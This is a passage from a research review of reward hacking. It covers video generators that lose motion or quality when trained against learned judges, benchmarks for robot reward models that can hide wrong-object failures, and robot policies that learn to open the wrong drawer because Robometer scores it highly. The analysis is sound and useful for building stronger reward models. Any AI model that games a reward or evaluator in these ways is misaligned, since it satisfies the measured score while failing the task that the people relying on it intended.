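These scores show which videos a judge would reward, but not whether a generator would learn to produce them. When Li, Gao and colleagues optimised video editors against such rewards, the reward rose as movement disappeared, an effect they called motion collapse.

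They first kept the editor's weights fixed and adjusted only the starting noise, one video at a time. For 40 steps they matched the video to a reference edit. For another 80 they maximised the composite, with its appearance terms capped so that only the part measuring consistency over time could improve. Motion fell by 55%, while CLIP-T, a measure of agreement between video and text, rose from 0.61 to 0.72. Because the cap isolates the flawed component, the experiment shows the direction of that component's effect but probably overstates its size in an ordinary run.

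They then fine-tuned the editor's weights by back-propagating the reward through the last denoising step. With the composite as the reward, motion fell by 28% across all clips and by 61% in those that originally had real motion, while text agreement improved again. The table gives the change in motion for this subset and for a second generator.

| Reward used in fine-tuning | UniVideo, clips with real motion | CogVideoX-2b |
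|---|---|---|
| Composite of metrics | −61% | +19% |
| VideoScore | −21% | −42% |
| Optical-flow metric | −35% | −88% |
| Motion-aware judge | +1% | +9% |

Picking the liveliest clips could by itself cause some decline in motion, since unusually high values tend to fall when measured again. But the motion-aware judge kept motion steady on the same clips, so the rewards must account for most of the difference. The sample is small, since the significance level reported for the livelier subset, 0.016 with every clip changing in the same direction, implies six clips, and the CogVideoX-2b runs used eight.

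The largest figures for UniVideo, 55% and 61%, come from the composite of metrics, not from a judge trained on human ratings. VideoScore, which is such a judge, reduced motion on both generators, though by less on UniVideo. The composite increased motion on CogVideoX-2b, so a judge's bias towards stillness is not enough to predict how a particular generator's motion will change.

The motion-aware judge receives the differences between successive frames as an extra input. It learned from pairs of clips, each with an original and a worse version that was slowed or frozen. A judge trained only on such pairs could learn to reward any movement, so Li, Gao and colleagues added clips with randomly shifted and rotated frames. Without these clips, the judge ranked the original above a randomly shaken clip only 53% of the time, so a generator could have earned reward by shaking the picture.

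Motion collapse has also occurred outside this experiment. Li, Gao and colleagues cite the technical report on LongCat-Video, a generator from the Chinese company Meituan. The report describes static videos caused by a reward, and the developers countered this by training on several rewards at once.

### Gains that reverse

Generators can also get worse in ways other than losing motion. *Diffusion-DRF* fine-tuned the same generator, Wan2.1-1.3B, with different rewards and tracked its overall score on VBench-2.0, a benchmark that combines 18 measures of creativity, common sense, controllability, human fidelity and physics. When the generator was trained on PickScore, its score began falling early and dropped far below its starting level. With VideoAlign, the score rose at first and then declined.

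The comparison tracks benchmark scores but not rewards. The rewards probably kept rising while quality fell, because training maximised them directly, but this is inferred rather than measured. The table reports each method's best checkpoint, which makes any method that later collapses look better than it is.

| Reward | Overall | Physics | Creativity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 52.99 | 48.40 | 53.79 | 58.6 |
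| PickScore | 49.62 | 51.13 | 35.97 | 29.5 |
| VideoAlign | 53.55 | 54.26 | 49.64 | 52.4 |
| Diffusion-DRF | 55.38 | 56.85 | 54.58 | 64.4 |

Training on PickScore halved the diversity of the videos, and clips in the paper took on a visual style nobody had asked for. The physics score still went up, so a developer who tested only physical plausibility would have counted the run as a success.

In the paper's own method, a frozen vision-language model answers several questions about each video's text match, physics and visual quality, and the generator is trained to make the desired answers and explanations more likely. Training with questions on only one topic made the generator worse overall than no training, and physics questions alone gave the lowest score, 51.81. Using all three topics gave 55.38. This suggests that questions on one topic penalised some of the shortcuts that satisfied questions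 on another.

More questions delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Training with Diffusion-DRF also collapses after about 3,000 steps. Longer reference explanations with step-by-step reasoning made training collapse sooner, with the score falling from 54.85 after 2,000 steps to 51.89 after 3,000. Good results therefore depend on stopping before the collapse, and a developer needs some measure other than the reward to know when to stop.

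### Retraining the judge during training

As training changes a generator, its videos become less like those the judge learned from. Some researchers therefore keep retraining the judge on the generator's newest output.

Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, used a judge that scores the compressed, noisy representation inside a video generator, which saves the computation needed to turn it into pictures. They first froze this judge and trained Wan2.1-1.3B against it. Blur appeared around update 15, the reward levelled off near 0.95 within about 20 updates, and the videos had collapsed by update 100.

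In a second version, they added a term that made the generator imitate real videos as well. The table shows how that run progressed. The column for moving clips gives the dynamic degree, which is the share of test videos that the VBench benchmark classes as moving.

| Training step | Reward | Moving clips | Imaging quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68% | 67.9 | 96.4 |
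| 500 | 0.673 | 54% | 67.1 | 97.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 28% | 64.2 | 97.6 |

The reward rose while more than half of the moving clips became static. Subject consistency, which measures how similar a subject looks from frame to frame, improved for the same reason the video-editing composite did.

However, another table in *CORE* lists a frozen-judge run in which motion had hardly changed by step 500 but imaging quality had already dropped to 60, so either the damage varies between runs or the tables conflict. The imitation term itself could also have removed some of the motion.

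Fine-tuning can reduce motion even without a reward. In *SHIFT*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an image-to-video generator on real clips by imitation alone, and its dynamic degree fell from 0.67 to 0.33. A loss of motion is therefore evidence of reward hacking only if a comparison run without the reward keeps its motion. Su and colleagues list no run with the imitation term alone. Their final method includes the term and increased motion, so imitation does not always reduce it.

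Retraining the judge did not solve the problem by itself. When Su and colleagues retrained it on the generator's latest videos, the share of clips with motion first rose to between 84% and 90%. It then fell to 17% in one run and 19% in another, both lower than with the frozen judge.

The cause was probably the generator's target score of 0.9. The retrained judge could barely tell real videos from generated ones and gave both about 0.55. The generator therefore never reached the target, and every update kept pushing it towards whatever raised the score slightly.

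CORE replaces the fixed target with the score of a real video for the same prompt. Once the generated video scores as high as the real one, CORE stops pushing its score up, which happened at 44% of the generator's updates. A further term pulls the features of the generated video towards those of the real one. The judge also learns to rank good real videos above poor ones, because otherwise it would only learn to recognise real footage.

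With all these parts, 82% to 87% of clips moved, varying with the settings and between tables. Subject consistency fell by three to five points. Su and colleagues trained each version in the comparison for only 100 steps beyond a shared checkpoint, while one of the earlier runs took up to 450 steps to fall from its peak to near-stillness. The comparison therefore shows that CORE avoids the early decline, but not that it stays stable in long training.

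Ye and colleagues used motion itself as the basis of their rewards. For pixel brightness $I$ and optical flow $\mathbf{u}$, they compute the residual

$$\delta = \frac{\partial I}{\partial t} + \mathbf{u}\cdot\nabla I,$$

which is the change in brightness that the movement of the pixels does not explain. Minimising it directly produced blurry, static video. In a frozen clip neither brightness nor position changes, so the residual is exactly zero, and the formula has the same trivial solution as the Newtonian penalty that made objects vanish.

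They therefore trained a network to distinguish the residuals of real videos from those of generated ones and used its score as the reward. A second network does the same for the paths of points tracked through the clip. The table shows how the results changed as they added safeguards. The motion score averages flicker, smoothness and dynamic degree. The last column is the Fréchet Video Distance, a statistical distance from real videos, where lower is better.

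| Version | Motion | Appearance | Distance from real videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 85.9 | 83.7 | 396 |
| Residual reward alone | 91.0 | 81.6 | 503 |
| With imitation at matching noise levels | 87.2 | 82.5 | 472 |
| With a judge that keeps learning | 87.3 | 83.1 | 451 |
| With the point-track reward as well | 87.0 | 83.6 | 402 |

Here the generator's visual quality declined instead of its motion. Ye and colleagues describe the first run as reward hacking and suggest that flickering textures can satisfy a reward that compares only neighbouring frames. Retraining the judge restored some of the lost quality, but less than the other safeguards combined.

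The safeguards also removed most of the gain. In the main comparison, the finished SHIFT model scored 84.69 on VBench overall, against 84.41 for the starting model. The distance from real videos is a poor measure of motion, because it improved from 396 to 323 under pure imitation even though dynamic degree halved.

### Four patterns in robot videos

Li, Lin and colleagues trained robot-video generators on two learned judges, VideoAlign and UnifiedReward-Flex. In *Reward as an Agent*, they sort the failures that received misleading scores into four patterns.

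| Pattern | What the video does | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Visual occlusion | Hides physical defects behind blur, shadows or objects | 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality (VideoAlign) |
| Motion degradation | Shows little or no movement, which leaves less to get wrong | 2.76 out of 5 for alignment (UnifiedReward-Flex) |
| Background simplification | Leaves out parts of the scene that are hard to generate | 0.80 out of 1 for visual quality (VideoAlign) |
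| Physical invalidation | Matches the prompt on the surface but breaks physical laws | 3.0 out of 5 for physics (UnifiedReward-Flex) |

Only the two VideoAlign scores are high. The others are near the middle of the scale, and the judges sometimes gave low scores on other criteria. The occluded clip got 0.35 for text match, and the physically invalid one got 1 out of 5 for alignment. Whether such clips earn a high total depends on how the developer combines the scores.

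The rewards stayed within a narrow range during this training, so the patterns are evidence of what the judges overrate but not of what optimisation makes more common.

Li, Lin and colleagues also tested judges on 180 fixed clips. According to the reference labels, 60 of these deserved no reward, because 57 showed a failed task and three did not show the outcome. Another 20 showed partial or complete success. VideoAlign and UnifiedReward-Flex gave a positive reward to all 60 clips that deserved none.

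That result may be less bad than it sounds. A judge with a graded score will rarely give exactly zero, so one that gave every failure 0.1 and every success 0.9 would also have rewarded 60 out of 60. Such a judge would be usable in GRPO, which depends only on how clips compare within a group. The gap between each judge's scores for failures and successes would be more informative, but the count doesn't measure it.

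The alternative that Li, Lin and colleagues propose is a vision-language model that works through several steps. It first describes the video without knowing the task, so that the instruction cannot influence what it reports. It separately lists what the task requires. It then compares the two, looks again at doubtful frames, and consults a point tracker and WMReward. Finally, it grades task completion $T$, physical plausibility $P$ and visual quality $V$, and a fixed formula combines them:

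$$R = (0.70\,T + 0.20\,P + 0.10\,V)(0.5 + 0.5\,P).$$

A generator trained on this sum can earn slightly more reward by keeping the robot still than by showing a flawed attempt at the task. A clean, plausible video in which the robot does nothing has $T = 0$ and $P = V = 1$, which gives a reward of 0.30. A video in which the robot partly completes the task with major physical defects has $T = 0.45$, $P = 0.25$ and $V = 1$, which gives 0.29.

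A failure gate sets the reward to zero when the model finds that the task failed or cannot verify the essential content. With everything else unchanged, the gate cut the number of negative clips that received a reward from 48 to 0. With a different underlying model, the number fell from 51 to 3. In one demonstration, the robot never grasped the cube it was meant to place, yet the formula gave a reward of 0.28 for physics and appearance before the gate reduced it to zero. The size of the effect suggests that the model had already recognised most failures and that adding partial scores was hiding them.

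The gate did not make the judge reject more good clips. Of the 20 clips that showed real progress, the number wrongly scored zero fell from three to none with one model and stayed at one with the other.

The system made no errors on these clips, but it could still make errors in training. Li, Lin and colleagues revised it through 16 versions while testing it on the same 180 clips. An automatic process, not people, produced the reference labels. In a second test, a model rated the system's rewards as reasonable for 178 of the 180 clips, but the system itself runs on that same model.

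The example negatives are also edited recordings. In one, the first frame repeats throughout. In another, every frame from the fourteenth onwards is shrunk to 6 by 4 pixels and enlarged again. A generator trained to maximize a reward may produce subtler failures than these.

Three generators trained with the new judge improved by 0.8 to 3.1 points on a set of questions about robot videos. Li, Lin and colleagues did not train matching generators on the standard judges, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the new judge. They list such trials and independent human evaluation as future work.

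### Selecting videos instead of training on the score

A developer can also use a judge without training a generator on it, by generating several videos and keeping the one with the best score. Yuan and colleagues did this with 16 videos per prompt on PhysicsIQ, a benchmark that gives a generator one frame of a filmed event and compares the generated video with the rest of the footage.

| Generator | No selection | Lowest surprise of 16 | Best of 16 by Qwen2.5-VL |
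|---|---|---|---|
| vLDM | 27.8 | 32.9 | 26.2 |
| MAGI-1 | 29.8 | 36.6 | 25.0 |
| Wan2.2 | 38.3 | 44.4 | 37.6 |
| Sora 2 | 42.3 | 46.4 | 38.7 |

Using surprise to select videos improved results for every generator. Using Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model, gave worse results than no selection, so a bad judge can make results worse even when no generator is trained on it.

The harm has a limit, however. If $p(x)$ is the probability that the generator produces video $x$, and $F$ is the fraction of its videos that score lower, then selection from $N$ samples produces $x$ with probability

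$$p^*(x) = N\,F^{\,N-1}\,p(x).$$

Since $F$ is at most 1, selection makes no video more than $N$ times as likely as before. If a trick appears in one of every 1,000 videos, it can appear in at most 1.6% of the videos selected from groups of 16, however much the judge overrates it. Under a KL penalty, though, a large enough error in the reward can make the same trick appear in most videos.

The limit protects only against rare failures. If a fifth of a generator's videos are nearly still and the judge ranks those above all others, 97% of groups of 16 will contain at least one, and a nearly still video will be selected from each of those groups.

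The experiments fit this account. When Li, Gao and colleagues selected from a video editor's ordinary outputs, they saw no loss of motion comparable to the loss under optimisation, though they limit this finding to the outputs they tested. Yuan and colleagues also tried steering the denoising steps with the gradient of surprise. Without selection, this raised the image-to-video score by 0.12 points for vLDM and not at all for MAGI-1. Selection and steering both leave the generator's weights unchanged, so these results are not evidence of what long training on surprise would do.

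The main worry about such training is that the generator may learn to produce motionless video. If nothing moves in the frames given to V-JEPA 2, the easiest prediction is that nothing will move next, and a frozen clip will match it. A sudden stop after real motion should raise the prediction error, but only in the windows that include the stop.

Selection by surprise did not noticeably favour still clips on PhysicsIQ. One of the benchmark's measures is how well a clip's motion overlaps in place and time with motion in the real footage, and a still clip has no motion to overlap. Selection by surprise raised the overlap from 0.146 to 0.239 for MAGI-1 and also raised it for the other three generators. Selection by Qwen2.5-VL lowered it for all four.

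A small observation in *Reward as an Agent* suggests the opposite. Li, Lin and colleagues report surprise values for seven robot videos. The two in which the robot never visibly handled the object had the lowest values, 0.41 and 0.43, while two successful sweeping videos had about 0.46 and 0.47. If surprise were unrelated to inactivity, there would be a 1 in 21 chance of those two ranking lowest. Seven clips are too few to settle whether the two are related, but a developer could easily test this by measuring surprise on the slowed and frozen clips that Li, Gao and colleagues used, before using surprise to train a generator.

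## Tests of robot reward models on recorded video

Tests on recorded video compare a reward model's scores with known outcomes. The results depend on which failures appear in the test recordings and in the model's training recordings.

### Making failures out of successes

The easiest way to label progress in a video is by the time at which each frame was filmed, because nobody has to watch the video. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, took videos from 24 sources, picked eleven evenly spaced frames from each video and labelled them 0.0, 0.1 and so on up to 1.0. But if a robot fumbles for a cup during the middle third of a clip, the labels keep rising even though the robot makes no progress.

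Wu and colleagues' network learned even these labels only roughly. Its average error on new videos was 0.302, compared with 0.378 for the general vision-language model it started from. If the eleven labels were equally common in the test, answering 0.5 every time would have given a lower error of 0.273.

A second weakness of time labels is that they make sense only for successful demonstrations, so a network trained on them alone sees no failures. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, therefore created examples of failure from successful demonstrations, taken mostly from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of about a million robot demonstrations. One method was to keep the video and change the instruction. A clip of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as partial progress if the new instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and as a failure if the new instruction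 is to clean the pot. They also cut clips short, before the robot had finished. They used language models to propose the new instructions and a vision-language model to filter out doubtful examples.

Each example has a score from 1 to 5:

| Score | State at the end of the video |
|---|---|
| 1 | No change relevant to the instruction |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements unmet |
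| 4 | One minor requirement unmet |
| 5 | Every requirement met |

Lee and colleagues added recordings from RoboArena, a project in which people scored real attempts by robot policies, many of them failures. They trained two versions of RoboReward, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 45,072 examples.

In the failures made from demonstrations, the robot still moves competently. A relabelled clip shows it doing a different task well, and a shortened clip shows it doing the right task well until the clip ends, so neither shows a slipping grip. Relabelling can imitate a wrong-object failure, but only when the new instruction names a similar object in the same scene.

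### RoboReward's benchmark

To test reward models, Lee and colleagues assembled 2,831 examples whose scores people had checked. None of the original task descriptions appears in the training data. The measure is mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and correct scores. The last row shows the smaller RoboReward model after training on RoboArena and the original demonstrations, without the artificially created failures.

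| Model | Error, whole benchmark | Error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| RoboReward 4B without made failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

RoboReward 8B is Qwen3-VL 8B with extra training, which cut its error by a quarter. It came first among 22 models, although its lead over GPT-5 mini was small. The general models date from 2025 and had no training on this scoring scheme. RoboReward 8B's accuracy was also uneven, with an error of 1.394 on recordings of one two-armed robot.

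The benchmark's overall score mostly measures performance on demonstrations and on failure examples made from those demonstrations. RoboArena supplies 1,000 of the 2,831 examples, but the score averages over the source datasets, and the published figures imply that RoboArena accounts for only about 5% of it.

In the last row, removing the artificial failures from training raised the error on the whole benchmark from 0.845 to 1.450 but hardly changed the error on RoboArena. Lee and colleagues conclude that RoboArena's failures, which come from a single type of robot, are too narrow to teach a model about failure in general. That is plausible, but the artificial failures in the test came from the same procedure as those in training. The network may therefore have partly learned to recognise the products of that procedure, which would not help with RoboArena's real failures. A test on real failures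 from other robots could distinguish between the two explanations.

### Robometer's comparisons

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained on more real failures. Their dataset has over a million recordings, covering 21 types of robot, and includes many failed attempts. It is hard to say how far a failed attempt had got at each moment, but easy to say that it went worse than a success. Robometer therefore receives an instruction and two videos, and learns to pick the video that fulfils the instruction better. The pairs come from three sources:

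- two attempts at the same task, one better than the other
- a video of the named task and a video of a different task
- a successful video and a copy in which part runs backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work

Robometer also learns time-based progress labels from successful videos. For a video of the wrong task, the progress label is zero throughout.

Liang and colleagues used two common measures. Progress correlation compares the score of each frame in a successful video with the frame's position in time, and ranges from −1 to 1. Kendall's τ measures ranking accuracy on videos of the same task. It is the number of video pairs ranked correctly minus the number ranked incorrectly, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, if eight pairs are ranked correctly and two incorrectly, τ is 0.6.

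A model that output only the elapsed time would get a perfect progress correlation without using the images, but a model has to detect failures to get a high τ. The table shows how the measures can diverge in an experiment on LIBERO-90, a set of simulated household tasks that were not in the training data.

| Training | Progress correlation | Kendall's τ | Average score of successes minus failures |
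|---|---|---|---|
| Time labels only | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| With comparisons | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

The network trained only on time labels had nearly the best progress correlation but gave successes only slightly more reward than failures. Adding comparisons to the training data lowered the correlation but improved the ranking.

The failures in this experiment came from replaying successful demonstrations with random noise added to the commands. Training and test failures were made the same way, so the τ of 0.92 applies to a kind of failure already seen in training. On real recordings from scenes outside the training data, Robometer reached 0.64, compared with 0.50 for RoboReward 4B and 0.47 for RoboReward 8B. When Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on RoboReward's data, it still reached 0.55, so its lead comes partly from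 the training method and partly from the larger dataset.

In a separate test, Robometer picked the better of two videos 97.6% of the time when they showed different tasks, and 82.5% of the time when they showed the same task done more or less well. The first figure is weak evidence about wrong-object failures, because different tasks usually involve different movements as well as different objects, whereas a robot that opens the upper drawer instead of the middle one moves in almost the same way. Liang and colleagues also tested whether Robometer could detect failures in 100 recordings. The 70 failures were evenly divided between irreversible mistakes, such as drops and spills, and attempts that stalled or ended too early, with no category for wrong-object failures.

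Liang and colleagues did see such failures when they used RoboReward to train a real robot. RoboReward frequently gave the highest score to unrelated behaviour, such as picking up the wrong object. They did not measure how often this happens on a fixed set of recordings.

Which models do well also depends on the benchmark. On RoboReward's benchmark, GPT-5 mini came second and had a lower error than a version of Robometer trained on RoboReward's data (0.691 against 0.75). On Liang and colleagues' recordings, a method that asks GPT-5 mini to estimate progress from shuffled frames had a τ of only 0.19. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to RoboReward's benchmark using a coarse five-point scale and scoring only the end of each video. In the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the general point that ordering, scoring error, preferences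 and success detection are different properties, so a model can do well on one and badly on another.

### How AUROC can hide a failure

Another common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{success}} > s_{\text{failure}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{success}} = s_{\text{failure}}).$$

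Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

In an invented test, a robot must put a red cup on a shelf. Four successful attempts score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. In nine of the ten failed attempts, the robot drops the cup or never reaches it, and all nine score below 0.5. In the tenth, it puts a blue cup on the shelf, and the judge gives this 0.75.

Four successes and ten failures make 40 success-failure pairs. The judge orders all 36 pairs with an easy failure correctly. The blue cup scores below two of the successes and above the other two, so the judge gets two of these four pairs right, no better than guessing. In total it gets 38 of 40 right, for an AUROC of 0.95. Even if the blue cup scored higher than every success, the AUROC would still be 0.90.

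Luo and colleagues write this as an exact formula. If deceptive failures are a fraction $\lambda$ of all failures, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{deceptive}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{easy}}.$$

In the example, this is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.95. Robometer showed the pattern on a drawer-opening robot, where its AUROC was 0.850 over all failures but 0.539 for wrong-drawer failures alone.

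AUROC therefore also depends on the policy that made the recordings. Suppose a different robot rarely drops anything, so that nine of its ten failures involve the blue cup, and the judge gives each of those nine a score of 0.75. The same judge now has an AUROC of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55.

Mean absolute error, like any average, can hide such failures too. A judge that gave 5% of the examples a 5 instead of a 1 and made no other mistakes would have an error of 0.2, far lower than any model's on RoboReward's benchmark.

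The remedy is to report results separately for each kind of failure, with enough recordings of each. If a judge rejects all 20 wrong-object failures in a test, it could still approve up to about 14% of such failures in general, at the 95% confidence level. A policy in training could then learn to produce the failures that the judge approves. Luo and colleagues also recommend adding training examples in which the robot performs the right action on another object in the scene.

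### Setbacks and recovery

A reward model that correctly identifies the final outcome can still mislead a policy if it keeps rewarding progress after the robot has dropped the object. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this problem in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*. It contains 3,156 recordings, about 15.7 hours in total, of a robot that handles parcels or scans and stores medicine bottles. Annotations mark the stages of each task and the frames where something goes wrong, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object.

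Running a successful video backwards, as Robometer's training does, is a poor substitute for recordings of real failures. The reverse of placing a bottle in a basket shows the gripper lifting the bottle out, whereas a real drop leaves the gripper empty and the bottle somewhere else.

In the benchmark, the correct progress value rises steadily within a stage, falls during an error, and then climbs faster to reach the end of the stage on time. If progress stands at $v$ and had been rising by $\alpha$ per frame, then during an error of $L$ frames it falls in each frame by

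$$\beta = \min(\alpha,\; v/L).$$

Suppose progress has reached 0.50 and is rising by 0.001 per frame when a 100-frame error begins. By the end of the error, the correct value has dropped to 0.40, whereas a label based on time would have risen to 0.60.

How far the value falls, however, depends on how long the error lasts and hardly on how much work it undoes. If a bottle slips and lands within half a second, or 15 frames, the value falls by only 0.015, even if the robot has to go back and grasp the bottle again. Wang and colleagues describe these values as a proxy for setbacks. A judge that reacted more strongly to the dropped bottle would score lower, although it might be right.

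Errors are also rare in the data, making up about 3% of the labelled frames in the bottle task and less than 0.1% in the parcel task. Wang and colleagues report that their progress estimator has a lower average error than an earlier method, SARM, and orders the frames better. Frames of ordinary progress dominate such averages, especially for parcels, so a separate result for the error frames would be better evidence that a model detects setbacks.

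Every recording ends in success, so the benchmark can test whether a judge lowers its score after a mistake, but not whether it scores a failed attempt as a success.

### Physical violations in generated videos

When a policy trains inside a world model, the judge has to score generated videos, in which the task can appear to succeed by impossible means. Chu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *WorldPhy*, had four people with experience in robotics rate about 2,000 such videos from three world models. They answered seven yes-or-no questions about each:

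- Do the robot arms and objects keep their number and identity?
- Are shapes and deformations plausible?
- Do joints stay connected and within their limits?
- Do solid things stay out of one another?
- Does the robot move objects only through real contact?
- Do support, falling and collisions look right?
- Does the robot follow the instruction?

An object violates the contact rule if, for example, it rises while the gripper closes on empty space, or if it keeps following the gripper after being released, with a gap between them.

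Chu and colleagues argue that general vision-language models miss such errors because they can be brief and fill only a small part of the picture. In one of their examples, GPT and Gemini models both missed a subtle violation that a network trained on the human ratings found and located. They also report that this network agreed with people better than GPT-6 Astra did on 1,400 ratings kept out of training. The videos in that test came from the same world models as the training videos, so the network's advantage may be smaller on videos from other models. The network tended to overlook subtle violations until they gave violations more weight in training.

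The test may even overstate how well general models do. GPT-6 Astra wrote an explanation for each violation that people had marked, with hints from them when it needed help. The annotators then discarded items whose explanations were wrong. Seven ratings for each of 2,000 videos would make 14,000, but just over 12,000 remained. Some of the missing ratings were probably for violations that GPT-6 Astra could not explain even with help.

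Chu and colleagues then used their network to rate 13 world models on 300 tasks. All 13 scored lowest on contact and on support and motion. Kling 3.0, which had the highest total score, followed the instruction in 99% of its videos but passed the contact test in only 85%, so at least 14% of its videos followed the instruction but broke the contact rule. A judge that checks only whether the robot followed the instruction would approve these videos, and a policy trained on its scores could learn movements that achieve nothing on a real robot.

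### From recordings to training

Lee and colleagues tested whether a reward model's accuracy on recordings predicts the success of robot policies trained with it. In simulation, they saved a reward model at several stages of its training, measured each version's error on held-out recordings, and trained policies with each version. Across three tasks, accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with the policies' success rate.

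Successive versions of one model tend to improve at everything at once, so evidence from them is weaker for choosing between two finished models with different blind spots. The success rate also does not show whether one kind of failure became more common. In the theoretical work on learned rewards, a low average error does not guarantee a good policy.

Tests on recorded video can show before training that a reward model has a blind spot, but they can't show which blind spot a policy will exploit. That depends partly on how often the policy already produces each failure, and training can also create behaviour that appears in none of the recordings. Poor test results are therefore a sound reason to repair a reward model, but one that does well may still miss failures that nobody thought to record.

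## Robot policies trained against learned rewards

Luo and colleagues trained robot policies against reward models with fixed weights to find out which of the models' blind spots a policy actually exploits. They judged the results using the simulator's record of where every object ended up, which the reward models never received.

### The drawer experiment

In the main task, a simulated robot arm must open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open. If the robot pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out and does not complete the task, the attempt counts as a wrong-object failure. All other failures, most of which achieve little, form a separate category.

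The policy is a diffusion model. After training only on demonstrations, it opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of attempts and the wrong one in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then adjusted all 252 million weights of its denoising network with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO compares each result with a learned prediction, whereas GRPO compares it with a group average. Each attempt received a single score when it ended. In control runs, that score was the true completion signal, which measures how far the middle drawer was open at the end as a fraction of 54 mm.

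The table shows the percentage-point change in each outcome, measured over 512 test attempts per policy. The last column counts every attempt in which the robot pulled out the upper drawer, including successful ones.

| Reward used in training | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failure | Upper drawer pulled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
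| True completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

The difference in wrong-object failures is unlikely to be due to chance. Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison between Robometer and the true signal with three more runs of each. Wrong-object failures rose by at least 7.4 points in all eight Robometer runs and by no more than 4.1 points in any of the eight control runs. The task, starting policy and optimiser were the same, so the reward caused the difference.

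Part of Robometer's gain in success also came from attempts in which the robot pulled out the upper drawer as well as the correct one. Across the eight runs, these successes rose by 5.1 points, while attempts that opened only the correct drawer rose by 4.8. With the true signal, the corresponding increases were 3.7 and 10.8 points.

A second starting policy, already trained against both reward models, gave a similar result on a different drawer layout. Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8 points. A control reward for each increment of true progress raised success by 13.3 points and lowered wrong-object failures by 1.6 points. Luo and colleagues also compared 2,560 pairs of attempts from the same starting conditions, before and after Robometer training. Clumsy failures, which had earned little reward, became successes in 302 pairs and wrong-object failures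 in 189. Successes became wrong-object failures in only 45 pairs.

The policies behaved much as they had in simulation when tested on a real arm, a Franka Research 3, in front of a full-scale copy of the simulated cabinet. None had trained on the real robot, and the researchers randomized the order of the policies within each round of trials. Wrong-object failures made up 8.3% of each policy's 120 trials before training, 24.2% after Robometer training and 10.0% after training on the true signal. The success rate rose from 10.8% before training to 17.5% with Robometer and 20.0% with the true signal. The 95% interval for the difference in wrong-object failures between the two rewards runs from about 4 to 25 percentage points, so it is fairly certain that Robometer training led to more of these failures, but not how many more. Robometer's 6.7-point gain in success could be due to chance.

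### Why the usual checks passed

Developers often accept a reward model if it separates successes from failures and if the success rate rises during training. Robometer passed both checks but was poor at separating successes from wrong-object failures. On the starting policy's attempts, its AUROC was 0.539 for wrong-object failures and 0.914 for all other failures. Its overall AUROC was still 0.850 because wrong-object failures made up only 17% of all failures.

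The average scores explain why the success rate rose too. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32. Both outcomes scored far above the overall average, so the formula for KL-regularised training predicts that both become more common and clumsy failures less common.

Luo and colleagues tested whether Robometer's scores depended on the drawer named in the instruction by rescoring 3,584 stored attempts under different instructions. With "pick up the cup", average scores fell to 0.02 or less, so the scores did depend on the kind of task. With an instruction to open the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75 and those that had opened the top one averaged 0.60. Robometer still scored the middle drawer higher, even though it was now the wrong one. RoboReward-8B did too, averaging 4.91 for the middle drawer and 4.83 for the top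 one on its five-point scale.

Subtracting the score under the wrong instruction from the score under the right one would make this error worse. Successes would score 0.68 − 0.75 = −0.07, below wrong-object failures at 0.62 − 0.60 = +0.02.

In a second set-up, the denoising network was frozen and the policy learned only which of 24 fixed noise sequences to start from. Optimisation could go much further in this set-up, because the policy could settle on whichever sequences scored best. The table shows a GRPO run, one of the five drawer runs with Robometer.

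| Policy | Average Robometer score | Successes out of 64 | Wrong-object failures out of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 12 | 8 |
| Trained on Robometer | 0.79 | 4 | 54 |
| Trained on true completion | 0.62 | 54 | 1 |

The policy trained on Robometer failed almost every time but outscored one that did the task, so this run meets even the strict definition of reward hacking in *Reward as an Agent*. All five runs increased wrong-object failures, and three clearly reduced success.

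Another reward, LIV, measures how well the final image matches the instruction. In a stacking task with a blue decoy cube, training on LIV reduced success and increased wrong-object stacks in all four runs. Policies trained on the true signal learned the task while their LIV scores fell, so LIV penalised better performance.

Wrong-object failures clearly rose in only 11 of the 29 settings tested with the fixed network, and in none of the six drawer runs with LIV.

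### Predictions made before training

If the explanation is right, it should be possible to predict which rewards will cause problems from the starting policy's attempts. An outcome should become more common when its average score is higher than that of the attempts it can replace. On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other attempt, so its average score should be compared with the average over all attempts.

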